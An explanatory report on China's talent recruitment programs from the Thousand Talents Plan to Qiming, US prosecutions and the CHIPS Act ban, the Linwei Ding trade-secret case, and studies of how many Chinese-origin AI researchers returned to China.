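# China's talent recruitment programs and returnee AI researchers

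## How the Thousand Talents Plan recruited scientists, 2008 to 2018

The Chinese government's talent recruitment programs offer pay, research grants and other benefits to bring researchers, or their expertise, from abroad. The Chinese Communist Party began the best known of these, the Thousand Talents Plan, in 2008, and the Ministry of Science and Technology took it over and reorganized it in 2019. Most of the recruits were Chinese scientists working in the West, above all in the United States. American officials came to see the plan as a way of taking technology, and the rise of Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) companies has since raised the related question of how much people trained abroad have contributed to China's AI research. Answering it requires distinguishing among researchers recruited by a program, those who came home for other reasons, and those who never left.

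The plan was a response to brain drain. Deng Xiaoping said in 1978 that China would send scientists overseas even if 5 percent of them failed to return. The losses were far larger, particularly after the army's assault on the Tiananmen Square protesters in 1989, and were worst among the most highly trained. As of 2013, 84 percent of Chinese graduates with American doctorates in science or engineering were still in the United States five years after graduating, according to figures that the China scholars David Zweig and Siqin Kang (2020) cite in *America Challenges China's National Talent Programs*. The pool of Chinese students and research scholars in the United States also grew more than fivefold in a little over 13 years, reaching roughly 370,000 by the start of 2020, according to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2020), which advises Congress.

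Many people returned to China. *Tracking the Current Rise of Chinese Pharmaceutical Bionanotechnology* gives a return rate for Chinese students of 15 percent in 2001 and more than 31 percent in 2006. Chinese speakers call returnees *haigui*, "sea turtles," a pun on the words for returning from overseas. A returnee is any Chinese person who studied or worked abroad and came back, with or without a program's help. But the government lacked returnees from the top of the scientific profession.

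China had been trying to bring scientists back from abroad for two decades before the Thousand Talents Plan began in 2008. In 1987 the State Education Commission, now the Ministry of Education, began paying young professors to return, and by the end of 2003 it had spent 144 million yuan on 2,218 of them, according to the US National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024). The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's largest research organization, started its Hundred Talents program in 1994, with packages of up to 2 million yuan. The ministry started its Changjiang Scholars program for university professors in 1998.

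Both later schemes had trouble getting scholars to spend enough time in China, a problem that recurred in the Thousand Talents Plan. The Changjiang program at first required scholars to return permanently. Too few would, so the ministry raised the quota for part-time awards, and between 2003 and 2011 it took on 615 part-time scholars and 901 full-time ones. The Academy of Sciences, by contrast, stopped giving part-time awards around 2004 because too many recipients rarely appeared.

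### Tracks, pay and obligations

The Thousand Talents Plan was the project of Li Yuanchao, who in 2007 became head of the Communist Party's Organization Department, the office that controls senior appointments. Li believed the party could use its powers of mobilization to bring scientists home full-time, which a ministry had failed to do. Cities came under pressure to announce targets. Beijing promised 500 recruits in five years, Guangzhou 300, and the inland city of Jinan 150, which was more than it could manage. But missing a target reportedly did not harm an official's career.

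By the mid-2010s the plan had five tracks: a long-term and a short-term track for established researchers, and one each for entrepreneurs, foreign experts and early-career scientists. The main plan had an age limit of 55. The early-career track, Young Thousand Talents, took people under 40, and the foreign-expert track could accept people up to 65.

An employer in China, usually a university or research institute, had to find the candidate and submit the application. According to *Bootstrapping Science* (Ash, Cai and colleagues, 2022), outside experts then reviewed the applications for Young Thousand Talents, interviewed candidates and drew up a preliminary list. A special office for the plan made the final choice together with a central party group on overseas recruitment.

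The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, has translated the 2011 rules for the foreign-expert track, *Detailed Rules for the “Thousand Talents Program” High-Level Foreign Expert Project*. The rules required experts to work in China for at least nine months a year for at least three consecutive years. The employer signed a work contract only after the plan's office had approved the expert, and the rules left the content of the job to that contract. If the expert broke the contract, the employer could ask the authorities to end the project, stop the support and recover part of the money.

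The sums depended heavily on how much time the recruit would spend in China. The table's amounts for established researchers come from the National Academies, those for young scientists from Ash and colleagues, and those for foreign experts from the translated rules.

| Track | Time in China | Paid to the recruit | Research money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established researchers, full-time | At least six months a year under the first rules | 1 to 1.5 million yuan to settle, plus 400,000 yuan a year | 3.5 million yuan |
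| Established researchers, part-time | Two to three months a year | 30,000 yuan for each month in China | 500,000 yuan |
| Young Thousand Talents | Full-time | 500,000 yuan | 1 to 3 million yuan |
| Foreign experts, long-term | Nine months a year for three years | 1 million yuan | 3 to 5 million yuan |

The full-time research grant for an established scientist comes to $489,000 and the part-time grant to $70,000, at the National Academies' exchange rate of about 7.2 yuan to the dollar. Employers could also find jobs for spouses and schools for children.

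Li had meant the plan to be full-time only, but few people signed up on those terms. In 2010 the plan added a part-time option, which let a recruit keep a job abroad and work in China for a few months a year. The part-time option quickly became the more popular one. *The Best are yet to Come* (Zweig, Kang and Wang, 2019) reports that the plan had 501 participants by the summer of 2011. About three quarters of them were academics and researchers, and 73.5 percent of those academics were part-time.

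Around 2012 and 2013, part-time participants also had stronger publication records than full-time ones. Zweig and colleagues found this by comparing CVs from three national programs on the number of papers, the standing of the journals, and the h-index, a citation measure (an h-index of 20 means 20 papers with at least 20 citations each). Full-time returnees may publish more in Chinese journals, which these measures can undervalue, and this could explain some of the gap. Still, the gap is what one would expect, because a scientist with a good professorship in California had much more to lose by giving it up than by spending the summer in Beijing.

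The part-time posts caused the US government much more trouble than the full-time ones. The National Academies argue that a graduate who moves home for good takes knowledge across the border once, while a scientist who goes back and forth can do so regularly and may set up a laboratory in China that mirrors the one in the United States. Part-time recruits also had obligations to two employers, and the American investigations that began in the later 2010s focused largely on whether scientists had disclosed their obligations to the Chinese one.

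### How many people, how many programs

Chinese media put the total number of Thousand Talents recruits at about 8,000 in 2018. Nearly half came through the youth branch, the only part of the plan with full public lists of names, so most of the careful research covers it. Employers nominated 1,035 candidates for the youth branch in 2011, and 152 won places. In 2017 they nominated 6,604, and 1,228 won places. Ash and colleagues traced the careers of all 3,589 people selected from 2011 to 2017 and found that 506, about one in seven, never took up the post.

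Two thirds of the young recruits were working in the United States when they were recruited, according to CSET's *The Youth Thousand Talents Plan and China's Military*. Most went to leading civilian universities, while about 8 percent went to one of 11 institutions that belong to China's defense industry or have close ties to it. Ash and colleagues found that 39.4 percent had earned their doctorates in China and 34 percent in the United States. Nearly all had research experience in a developed country, typically a few years as a postdoctoral researcher.

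Thousand Talents was one of many talent programs, though the total depends on what one counts. CSET's *Chinese Talent Program Tracker*, whose newest cited source dates from July 2020, lists 43 national programs, and CSET found more than 200 others run by provinces, cities and other lower levels of government. Some of the 43 entries belong to the same scheme, since each of the five Thousand Talents tracks has its own entry and Changjiang Scholars has three. The National Academies give lower figures for 2019, with 13 programs run by six national bodies and at least 183 run by local governments. Only two of CSET's national entries mention AI by name, and both date from 2018 and concern training at Chinese universities.

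### Did the young recruits do better in China?

The best-known test of the plan's results is *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful ...?* (2023), which Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang published in *Science*. They studied the first four cohorts, selected between 2011 and 2013. The program offered scientists a tax-free payment of 500,000 yuan (about $74,000) and a start-up grant of 1 to 3 million yuan. In the study's sample, 339 scientists accepted and moved to China, and 73 declined and stayed abroad.

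*Evaluating the Success of China’s “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program*, from Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions (SCCEI), compares scientists who accepted the program's offers with those who declined, using their records before the move. More than half of the recruits had doctorates from programs in the world's top 100, and they ranked around the top 15 percent of early-career researchers in the United States with Chinese surnames. Those who declined ranked higher, around the top 10 percent. They had been publishing 2.93 papers a year, against 2.39 for the recruits, and held an average of $30,365 a year in research grants, against $4,439. Eighty-nine percent of them had faculty posts abroad, compared with 14 percent of the recruits, most of whom worked in someone else's laboratory.

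The offer appealed most to people who could run a laboratory but couldn't get one funded in the West. "They didn’t have the opportunity to become PIs in the U.S. and EU," Wang told Axios for *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023). A PI, or principal investigator, is the scientist who heads a research group.

To measure the effect of moving, the authors used a different comparison group, pairing each returnee with scientists who had stayed in academia abroad. According to a 2023 explanation from the University of Hong Kong (HKU), Wang's employer, these peers had earned doctorates at the same institution, in the same field and period, and had very similar early publications and citations. After the move, the returnees published 27 percent more papers than these peers, and they also published more in high-impact journals. They were first author slightly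 less often, but they were last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the laboratory, on 2.4 times as many papers.

Shi, Liu and Wang attribute most of the returnees' publishing lead to funding and staff. When they adjusted for funding and team size, the lead in last-authored papers fell from 2.4 times to 1.4 times, and the lead in total papers nearly disappeared. This explanation also fits the differences they found between fields. The gains were largest in chemistry, the life sciences and engineering, where researchers can do little without equipment and assistants, and there was no such gain in mathematics or theoretical physics.

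It is hard to tell from this evidence whether the plan caused scientists to return. The returnees chose to go, and they may differ in ambition or family circumstances from peers with identical CVs who stayed abroad. The comparison is also between returning with the award and staying abroad, so it cannot show how many of the 339 would have accepted an ordinary job offer in China. Tracking rejected applicants would help answer that question, but the public lists name only the winners, leaving out about 12,600 unsuccessful applications between 2011 and 2017. In *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of Chinese Science System*, Cao, Baas and colleagues (2019) also argued that a full assessment of China's talent programs would need data on unsuccessful applicants.

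Studies disagree about the productivity gain. Marini and Yang (2021), in *The research productivity of Chinese academic returnees from the Global West*, also found that young recruits published more after returning. Ash and colleagues, in a preliminary draft, found no net gain. They matched recruits from all the cohorts to scholars who met the plan's criteria but did not win an award, and followed both groups for six years. The recruits' output fell for about three years after the move, then recovered enough to offset the loss. Their new colleagues benefited more clearly, each publishing roughly 0.6 more papers in the long run. This effect was stronger when the recruit had a foreign doctorate, which suggests that the colleagues were learning from the recruits.

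### From scientists to AI researchers

These results describe science in general. Computer science was one of the plan's main fields, according to *Talent hat, cross-border mobility, and career development in China* (2024), which covers 1,563 of the young recruits, but AI is only part of computer science. It is unclear which of the findings by field apply to AI. Training large models takes expensive hardware and big teams, as chemistry does, while machine learning theory needs about as little equipment as mathematics.

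Studies of AI researchers therefore use other data, often treating researchers who published at NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, as a sample of the field's top researchers. NeurIPS is large and selective, it publishes its author lists every year, and anyone can look up where those researchers studied and now work. The sample favors people who publish, so it misses engineers at companies that keep their methods private.

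The same studies treat the country of a researcher's first degree as their origin, because CVs list degrees but rarely citizenship. Chinese-origin researchers therefore include a graduate of Tsinghua University in Beijing who became an American citizen years ago, but not someone who grew up in Shanghai and went to college in Michigan. If a Chinese-origin author now works in Beijing, their CV will usually show whether they ever left China, but seldom whether a talent program paid for their return.

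## How the US government described and policed the programs, 2018 to 2026

From 2018 the US government treated undisclosed ties to the talent programs as a criminal matter. Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative that November. The Justice Department described it as the country's leading effort against economic espionage and intellectual property theft, and its main tool was criminal prosecution, according to an account on CSET's website. In 2019 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Threats to the U.S. Research Enterprise*, the fullest official case against the talent programs.

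### What American officials alleged

The subcommittee described the programs as a trade in which China offers salaries, research funds and laboratory space, and people doing research in the United States send what they learn to China. Federal prosecutors used almost the same wording six years later in the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. The description covers both legal conduct and plainly criminal conduct, and officials have often discussed the two together.

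The most serious allegation is theft. One of the subcommittee's examples was a talent program member at a US national laboratory who took more than 30,000 electronic files before leaving for China. The FBI has warned that the programs give Chinese nationals an incentive to steal foreign technology, as The Wire China notes in its account of Ding's trial.

A separate allegation is that some researchers hid jobs and income. Applicants for federal grants have to disclose their other positions and funding, so that the agency can judge whether they have time for the work and whether someone else is already paying for it. A scientist who conceals a salary from China may therefore have lied to the US government, even without passing on any secrets. The subcommittee found that some Chinese contracts encouraged members to hide their membership, and that some members ran "shadow labs" in China that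 duplicated their American research.

However, much of what a scientist knows is nobody's property. Someone who moves to Beijing and teaches students what they learned in Boston has usually broken no law, and the FBI told American companies in 2015 that associating with the talent programs was itself legal. The subcommittee still objected, but on a question of science policy that a criminal court can't settle. It believed American taxpayers were funding research that China then used for economic and military gain.

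Chinese officials have defended recruitment abroad as a way to build an innovative economy and help talent move between countries, and have said that China respects intellectual property rights. This defense addresses the complaint about lawful transfer better than the one about secrecy, because contracts under a program with ordinary aims can still put recruits in trouble with their American employers.

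### Two professors on trial

The China Initiative's best-known conviction was that of Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent. Lieber had a Thousand Talents contract with Wuhan University of Technology that promised up to $50,000 a month, about $158,000 in living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. Prosecutors charged him with lying to federal authorities about his ties to the program and the university, but not with stealing anything. In December 2021 a jury convicted him on six counts of making false statements, filing false tax returns and failing to report a foreign bank account. The trial judge later refused to overturn the verdict, finding enough evidence that Lieber's statements were literally false, according to Mass. Lawyers Weekly's *Criminal* (2022). In 2023 he was sentenced to the two days he had already spent in jail, six months of home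 confinement and a $50,000 fine.

Anming Hu, a nanotechnologist at the University of Tennessee, was the 12th professor of Chinese origin or descent charged under the China Initiative and the first to go to trial. Prosecutors accused him of hiding his connection to Beijing University of Technology while receiving research funding from NASA, which Congress has barred from funding joint work with China. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and on September 9, 2021, Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu of wire fraud and false statements, as Thomas (2021) reported in *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative*. The judge had seen no evidence that Hu worked with a Chinese university on the NASA-funded research, and he found the evidence of malign intent unconvincing.

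Both men faced charges over what they had told the government. Critics said the initiative turned paperwork failures of this kind into crimes and singled out ethnic Chinese scientists. *MIT Technology Review* counted 148 people charged in the initiative's cases by late 2021 and found that 88 percent were of Chinese heritage. Some of that imbalance arose because the talent programs mostly recruited Chinese scientists, but that doesn't explain why so many of the cases against academics failed.

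Matthew Olsen, head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, ended the China Initiative in February 2022. He said that genuine security concerns had driven the cases and that he had found no bias in prosecutors' decisions. But he acknowledged that grouping cases under one country's name had fed a harmful perception that the department held people with ties to China to a different standard. The department would continue to prosecute Chinese espionage but would consider more carefully whether grant disclosure cases warranted criminal prosecution.

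By then many scientists were afraid. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed 1,304 faculty members of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, a period that included Olsen's announcement. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid of conducting research, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. The respondents were volunteers, and frightened people may have been more likely to answer. The survey also took place during the pandemic, amid anti-Asian violence, and had no earlier round for comparison, so it can't isolate the effect of the prosecutions. Nor does it show how many of those who had thought about leaving did so. Still, if even half of those figures held for all faculty of Chinese descent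 at American universities, the initiative would have given Chinese universities a stronger recruiting argument than any settlement payment.

### What the 2022 law forbids

In the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, Congress created a category called the malign foreign talent recruitment program and barred federally funded researchers from joining one, rather than relying on prosecutors to prove afterward that a researcher had lied. A program has to meet both parts of the definition to count as malign.

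One part concerns the bargain. The recruit must receive something of value, which can be cash, research funding, free travel, a title or the promise of a better career. In exchange, the recruit must do or accept at least one of the following:

- transfer intellectual property or nonpublic information without authorization, if an American entity owns it or a federal award paid for it;
- recruit other researchers into the program;
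- take a job or set up a laboratory or company abroad in violation of the terms of a federal award;
- be unable to leave the contract except in extraordinary circumstances;
- do work that limits the recruit's capacity to carry out a federal award, or that substantially duplicates it;
- apply for, and win, money from the foreign government's funding agencies on behalf of the foreign institution;
- leave the American university or funding agency out of the acknowledgments, against its rules;
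- hide participation from the university or the agency;
- have a conflict of interest or commitment that breaches the terms of a federal award.

The other part of the definition concerns the sponsor, which must be a country of concern (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea), an entity based in one, or an institution or program on lists kept by the Defense Department. An unlisted Canadian fellowship is therefore outside the definition, even if its contract terms meet the first part.

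If a physicist in Michigan with a federal grant accepts a paid summer post in Beijing under a contract that forbids telling the university, the post meets the definition of a malign foreign talent recruitment program. Giving a talk at a conference in Shanghai, or writing a paper with a colleague there in an open collaboration, ordinarily does not. Whether the physicist may hold a disclosed part-time post with an unremarkable contract depends on the terms of the grant. Staff of federal research agencies may not join any foreign talent recruitment program, malign or not.

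Funding agencies apply the ban mainly through signed certifications. Since May 2024, the National Science Foundation has required senior researchers on a proposal to certify that they belong to no malign program, and lead researchers must repeat the certification each year of the award. The National Institutes of Health adopted the same standard forms for applications due on or after January 25, 2026. The signed certification makes a future case like Lieber's simpler to bring, because researchers now answer an explicit question. It also gives honest applicants a clearer warning than Hu had.

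The ban in the CHIPS and Science Act applies to federally funded research, which leaves out most of the people who build large AI models. An engineer at Google or OpenAI who applies to a Chinese talent program doesn't violate the Act. The government has to rely on trade secret law instead, and in Ding's case it tried to use a talent program application as evidence of espionage.

### Linwei Ding and the Shanghai application

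Ding finished college in Dalian in 2010, took a master's degree at the University of Southern California and joined Google in 2019. He worked on the software that links thousands of chips into a single system for training AI models. According to The Wire China's account of the trial, his route back to China began with a private recruiter, whom he first contacted in August 2020. The recruiter put him in touch with six Chinese companies, mostly without success. One of them, Meituan, thought he had too little experience developing graphics chips. In spring 2022, the recruiter introduced him to the chairman of Rongshu Lianzhi, a Beijing startup, which offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800).

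Ding started copying Google's files on May 21, 2022. He pasted text and screenshots into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A Google security engineer testified that copying files this way removed the identifying details that the company's monitoring software looked for. By May 2, 2023, when this series of uploads ended, Ding had moved more than 1,000 files, including designs for Google's own AI chips and for the software that coordinates them.

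Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan, which joined a Beijing startup incubator called MiraclePlus. The first clear state involvement came that autumn. Ding met a state-owned Shanghai group that discussed investing 10 million yuan, visited officials at a government-backed industrial zone in Chongqing, and listed a state-owned supercomputer maker as a prospective customer. Around early December he applied to a talent program run by Shanghai's Xuhui district. In the application he said he would return to China, preferably to Shanghai, and help the country build world-class computing infrastructure.

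Prosecutors charged Ding twice for each of seven categories of secrets, once with theft of trade secrets and once with economic espionage. Theft of trade secrets requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and carries up to 10 years in prison per count. Economic espionage requires that the defendant intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls, and carries up to 15. Ding argued that no government had sponsored him and that he had disclosed nothing. District Judge Vince Chhabria rejected both arguments because the law requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, but he thought it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese state rather than himself, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025).

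The application therefore mattered mostly to the espionage counts. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* cited it alongside evidence that Ding hoped to help two state-controlled entities develop a supercomputer and custom chips. The defense presented him as an engineer preparing to leave his job, like many in Silicon Valley, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone. On January 29, 2026, the jury convicted him on all 14 counts after less than three hours of deliberation. The FBI called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

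Judge Chhabria doubted the economic espionage charges because Ding's uploads ended in May 2023, before his dealings with state bodies that autumn. Prosecutors answered that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had conceived the whole plan as early as May 2022. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria called their theory a "real stretch" and said they had never tied the later intent to the earlier theft, Courthouse News reported in *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

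One way around this problem was to treat Ding's download of the files to his own laptop as a separate theft. He downloaded them in December 2023, the same month as the talent program application, so the application would have been evidence of what he intended at about the time of that theft. But Chhabria doubted that a man could steal the same files twice, and he said prosecutors had not presented the download to the jury as a theft.

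On August 20 Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and let the theft counts stand. He wrote that no evidence at trial tied Ding's colleagues in China to the Chinese government or indicated that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in that government. The evidence suggested only that by the last four months of 2023 "he developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

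The application was good evidence that, by December 2023, Ding wanted to move to Shanghai with the state's support, but it was weak evidence of why he had copied the files up to 19 months earlier. It also didn't show that a talent program had recruited him. Prosecutors described the application in the indictment but did not allege that the district had accepted him, paid him or asked for Google's secrets, and a headhunter and a startup had drawn him toward China well before he applied. His promise to help China is also hard to read as a confession, because anyone asking a government for money has reason to describe the project as a national service.

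The ruling leaves it possible to prove economic espionage. In 2024 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction of Xiaoqing Zheng, a former General Electric engineer, for conspiring to commit it, and rejected his claim that the evidence was insufficient. Ding's prosecutors lacked evidence of intent from the time of the theft. The case also raised the older complaint about singling out China. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding* case page. In June 2026, however, he rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury.

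On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding appealed.

While the appeal was pending, the State Department sanctioned both Zhisuan and the firm behind MiraclePlus, along with three related investment partnerships. In an October 19 statement quoted in IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026), department spokesman Tommy Pigott called trade secret theft "a serious threat to US economic, foreign policy, and national security interests." The January 2023 sanctions law covers foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, and it bars Americans from buying significant amounts of the targets' shares or debt, according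 to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The government could therefore act against Ding's backers without proving the link to the Chinese state that had failed in court. Beijing strongly opposed the sanctions, ABC News reported in *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Xuhui talent program was not sanctioned.

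## Successor programs and the AI researchers who returned, 2019 to 2026

China stopped promoting the Thousand Talents Plan in 2018, as American investigations of scientists spread, but it kept recruiting. In August 2023 Reuters reported that the plan's main replacement was Qiming, or "Enlightenment," run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The report, which appeared in the South China Morning Post as *Tech war*, drew on three people who knew about the recruitment drive and on more than 500 government documents from 2019 to 2023. The ministry did not answer Reuters' questions.

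### Qiming

The three people said that signing bonuses were typically 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), and that recruits could also get a subsidy for buying a home. The bonus alone is at least double the settlement payment that full-time recruits received under the old plan. Two of the people said Qiming's fields included "sensitive" or "classified" ones such as semiconductors. Most successful applicants had studied at top American universities and had at least one PhD.

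Qiming doesn't publish its recruits' names, and central government websites don't mention the program. Reuters found that thousands of people had applied to Qiming and related programs but couldn't establish how many had been hired. One of the few recipients it could name was Ma Yuanxiao, a chip researcher at the Beijing Institute of Technology with a doctorate from the University of Hong Kong, whose university's website listed a 2021 award. Without lists of winners, researchers can't study Qiming's recruits the way Shi, Liu and Wang studied the Young Thousand Talents.

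Top officials kept Qiming secret, but recruiters advertised it on LinkedIn and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. One headhunting firm in Hangzhou said a researcher could receive up to 15 million yuan, and promised "diamonds, bags, cars and houses" to anyone who recommended a successful candidate. The city of Huzhou offered employers up to 1.5 million yuan when the program accepted people they had nominated.

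Results were modest in the few places that reported them. Zhuji, a small city in Zhejiang province, said in October 2022 that it had more than 200 applicants for talent programs, mainly Qiming. It also said that only eight of the previous year's successful candidates had returned to China. Zhejiang's own program, the Kunpeng Plan, aimed to attract 200 technology experts in five years and had recruited 48 by June 2022, about three years after its launch.

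Many Chinese chip experts abroad were wary of returning, two sources told Reuters. They worried about the political environment, China's weaker position in chips, and programs that could suddenly lose government support. Those with foreign citizenship or permanent residency also feared American investigations, and since October 2022 US rules had restricted US citizens and permanent residents from supporting advanced chip production in China. Some experts were instead offered jobs at a Chinese chip company's overseas operations. This lets China use their expertise without their moving back, much as the Thousand Talents Plan's part-time posts did.

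### The programs that still advertise

China has continued to recruit young academics openly. CSET's tracker marks Young Thousand Talents as "absorbed," and the National Natural Science Foundation of China now runs a very similar scheme, the Excellent Young Scientists Fund (Overseas), which Communication University of China dates to 2021. The fund supports researchers under about 40 with 1 to 3 million yuan over three years, according to the 2026 call from Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen (SIGS). Young Thousand Talents had the same age limit and range of research grants.

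Winners must resign their overseas jobs and work full-time in China for at least three years, according to the 2026 call from the Shanghai Astronomical Observatory. This rule prevents them from working for two employers at once, which was central to many American prosecutions.

The foundation ran the competition twice in 2025, announcing the additional round on July 30. The East is Read's *China adds science funding for young global talents* pointed out that the Trump administration was cutting American research budgets at the time. Shenzhen University (2026) was advertising the fund again in August 2026.

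Cities run their own programs alongside the national ones. *China in Transition*, from the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, describes the result as a coordinated competition between central and local government. Most of the city programs offer much less money than Qiming. Shanghai offers scientific researchers a fixed 300,000 yuan (about $44,150) each, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Applications open for the 2026 Shanghai Magnolia Talent Program Pujiang Project* (2026). Beijing launched a drive for overseas students in May 2026 with rewards of up to 2 million yuan, but only for winners of an entrepreneurship competition, according to *When Youth is in Its Prime* (2026).

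Some of this money goes to people who have already moved. A technology zone in Wuhan offers rewards to scientists and engineers who returned as far back as January 2021, according to China Services Info's *OVC launches global talent recruitment initiative* (2026). The national fund's 2026 round accepted people who had come back since January 2025. So a researcher with a talent award on their CV may have returned to take a job for other reasons and applied for the money afterward.

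### Few foreigners

The young scientists' fund is open to people who aren't ethnically Chinese, and China has also introduced the K visa for young science and technology workers. Few foreign AI researchers have come, however. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, one person had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The ratio compares how many people were working in each country, not how many moved that year.

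Even the one person counted as a foreigner in that ratio may be a Chinese citizen. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the figure comes from a study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, a research center, who followed the careers of NeurIPS authors from first degree to current employer. If the study assigned nationality by first degree, as such studies usually do, a Chinese citizen who went to college in America and then returned would count as an American moving to China.

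Omar Yaghi, who won the 2025 Nobel Prize in chemistry, joined Tsinghua University in 2026 to lead a new research center that uses AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026). But Yaghi is a chemist, and the AI researchers on the newspaper's list are Chinese.

### Three returnees

Yang Zhilin graduated from Tsinghua in 2015 and earned a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, where he was lead author of widely cited papers. He returned to China and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which has raised more than a billion dollars and makes the Kimi models, among the strongest that anyone can download. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives founding the company as the reason for his return.

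Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for the Chinese internet company Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist, according to a Nikkei Asia report republished by KrASIA. The report doesn't include Yao's reasons, but the seniority of the job is an obvious attraction.

Ling Haibin, who created the first mobile app for identifying plants, gave up a professorship at Stony Brook University in New York for a full-time post at Westlake University in Hangzhou. The South China Morning Post included Ling among dozens of scientists who left the United States and Britain in the first half of 2026. The newspaper said the group's reasons included poor funding and a lack of chances for Chinese academics to lead projects, but it didn't attribute either reason to Ling.

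No talent program is publicly known to have been involved in any of these three moves. For Yang, a program's money would hardly have mattered, since even the largest typical Qiming bonus is less than a thousandth of what Moonshot has raised. For Yao and Ling, the lack of a known link is weaker evidence that no program was involved, because Qiming keeps its recruits' names private.

### Pay, work and suspicion

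Researchers can usually earn more by staying in America. Skillen reports in *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* that pay packages in Silicon Valley are often double or triple those at China's big technology companies. For an engineer who earns $450,000 a year in California and would earn half that in Beijing, a Qiming signing bonus would make up the difference for about two to three years, before tax. Chinese AI and chip companies have started giving employees shares to keep them, according to Stan. Those shares could be worth more than the bonus if the company does well.

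The work available in China better explains what has changed. Five or ten years ago, a researcher who wanted to train leading AI models had few places to do it there. Now there are many, and several, including ByteDance, Ant Group and Kuaishou, had recruiting booths at the 2025 NeurIPS conference in San Diego. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance told Nikkei Asia, "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too."

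Early-career researchers who had gone home, or moved back and forth, gave The Economist a similar account in early 2026, citing a strong job market, interesting opportunities and being near family. Some still thought America had the better research environment, and some complained about the competition and long hours at Chinese companies. Skillen quotes an observer who says that bureaucratic and political constraints remain heavy in Chinese universities and that some returnees lose their international collaborators.

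American policy has added reasons to leave. Visa restrictions from 2018 onward left many Chinese students unsure whether they could finish their degrees. Researchers told Sheehan and Zhuang that US customs officers had confiscated and searched their devices or those of their colleagues. Some returnees have cited possibly biased enforcement of espionage laws, according to CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to Chinese institutions. The Trump administration has since proposed a $103,265 fee on new H-1B visas, the usual work visa for skilled foreigners.

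These pressures affect students more than established researchers. A visa fee matters little to a professor with tenure and a green card, who would also lose a great deal by moving, but a student about to graduate may need a new visa to take any American job. Recent graduates should therefore be more willing than established researchers to return to China, and the available counts are consistent with that.

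### Ten in a hundred

The most direct measurement comes from tracking established researchers. In 2020 the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, published a study that traced the 675 people who wrote 175 papers randomly sampled from the 1,428 accepted at NeurIPS 2019. Exactly 100 of them had a first degree from a Chinese university and were studying or working at an American institution in 2019. Matt Sheehan, who had worked on that study, looked up the same 100 people in 2025 with Sophie Zhuang, his colleague at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

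Eighty-seven were still at American institutions. Ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were at institutions in other countries. Forty-one of the 87 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were still doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers.

If the 100 authors were a simple random sample, the true share who left for Chinese institutions would probably be between about 5 and 18 percent. The real range may be somewhat wider, because the original study sampled papers rather than individuals, and coauthors from the same laboratory may make similar choices. Even at 18 percent, more than four in five would not have left for China.

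The study also classified institutions by the location of their headquarters. For example, a researcher who moved from Microsoft in Seattle to its AI research facilities in Beijing would apparently still count as working for an American institution. The 87 are therefore people who stayed with American organizations, and the number living in the United States could be slightly lower.

Of the ten who left for Chinese institutions, five became professors at top Chinese universities, two took leadership roles at large technology companies, and two, including Yang, founded startups. Sheehan and Zhuang don't describe the tenth person's job. A low rate of return can still matter a lot to China if the people who return include the founder of one of its leading AI companies.

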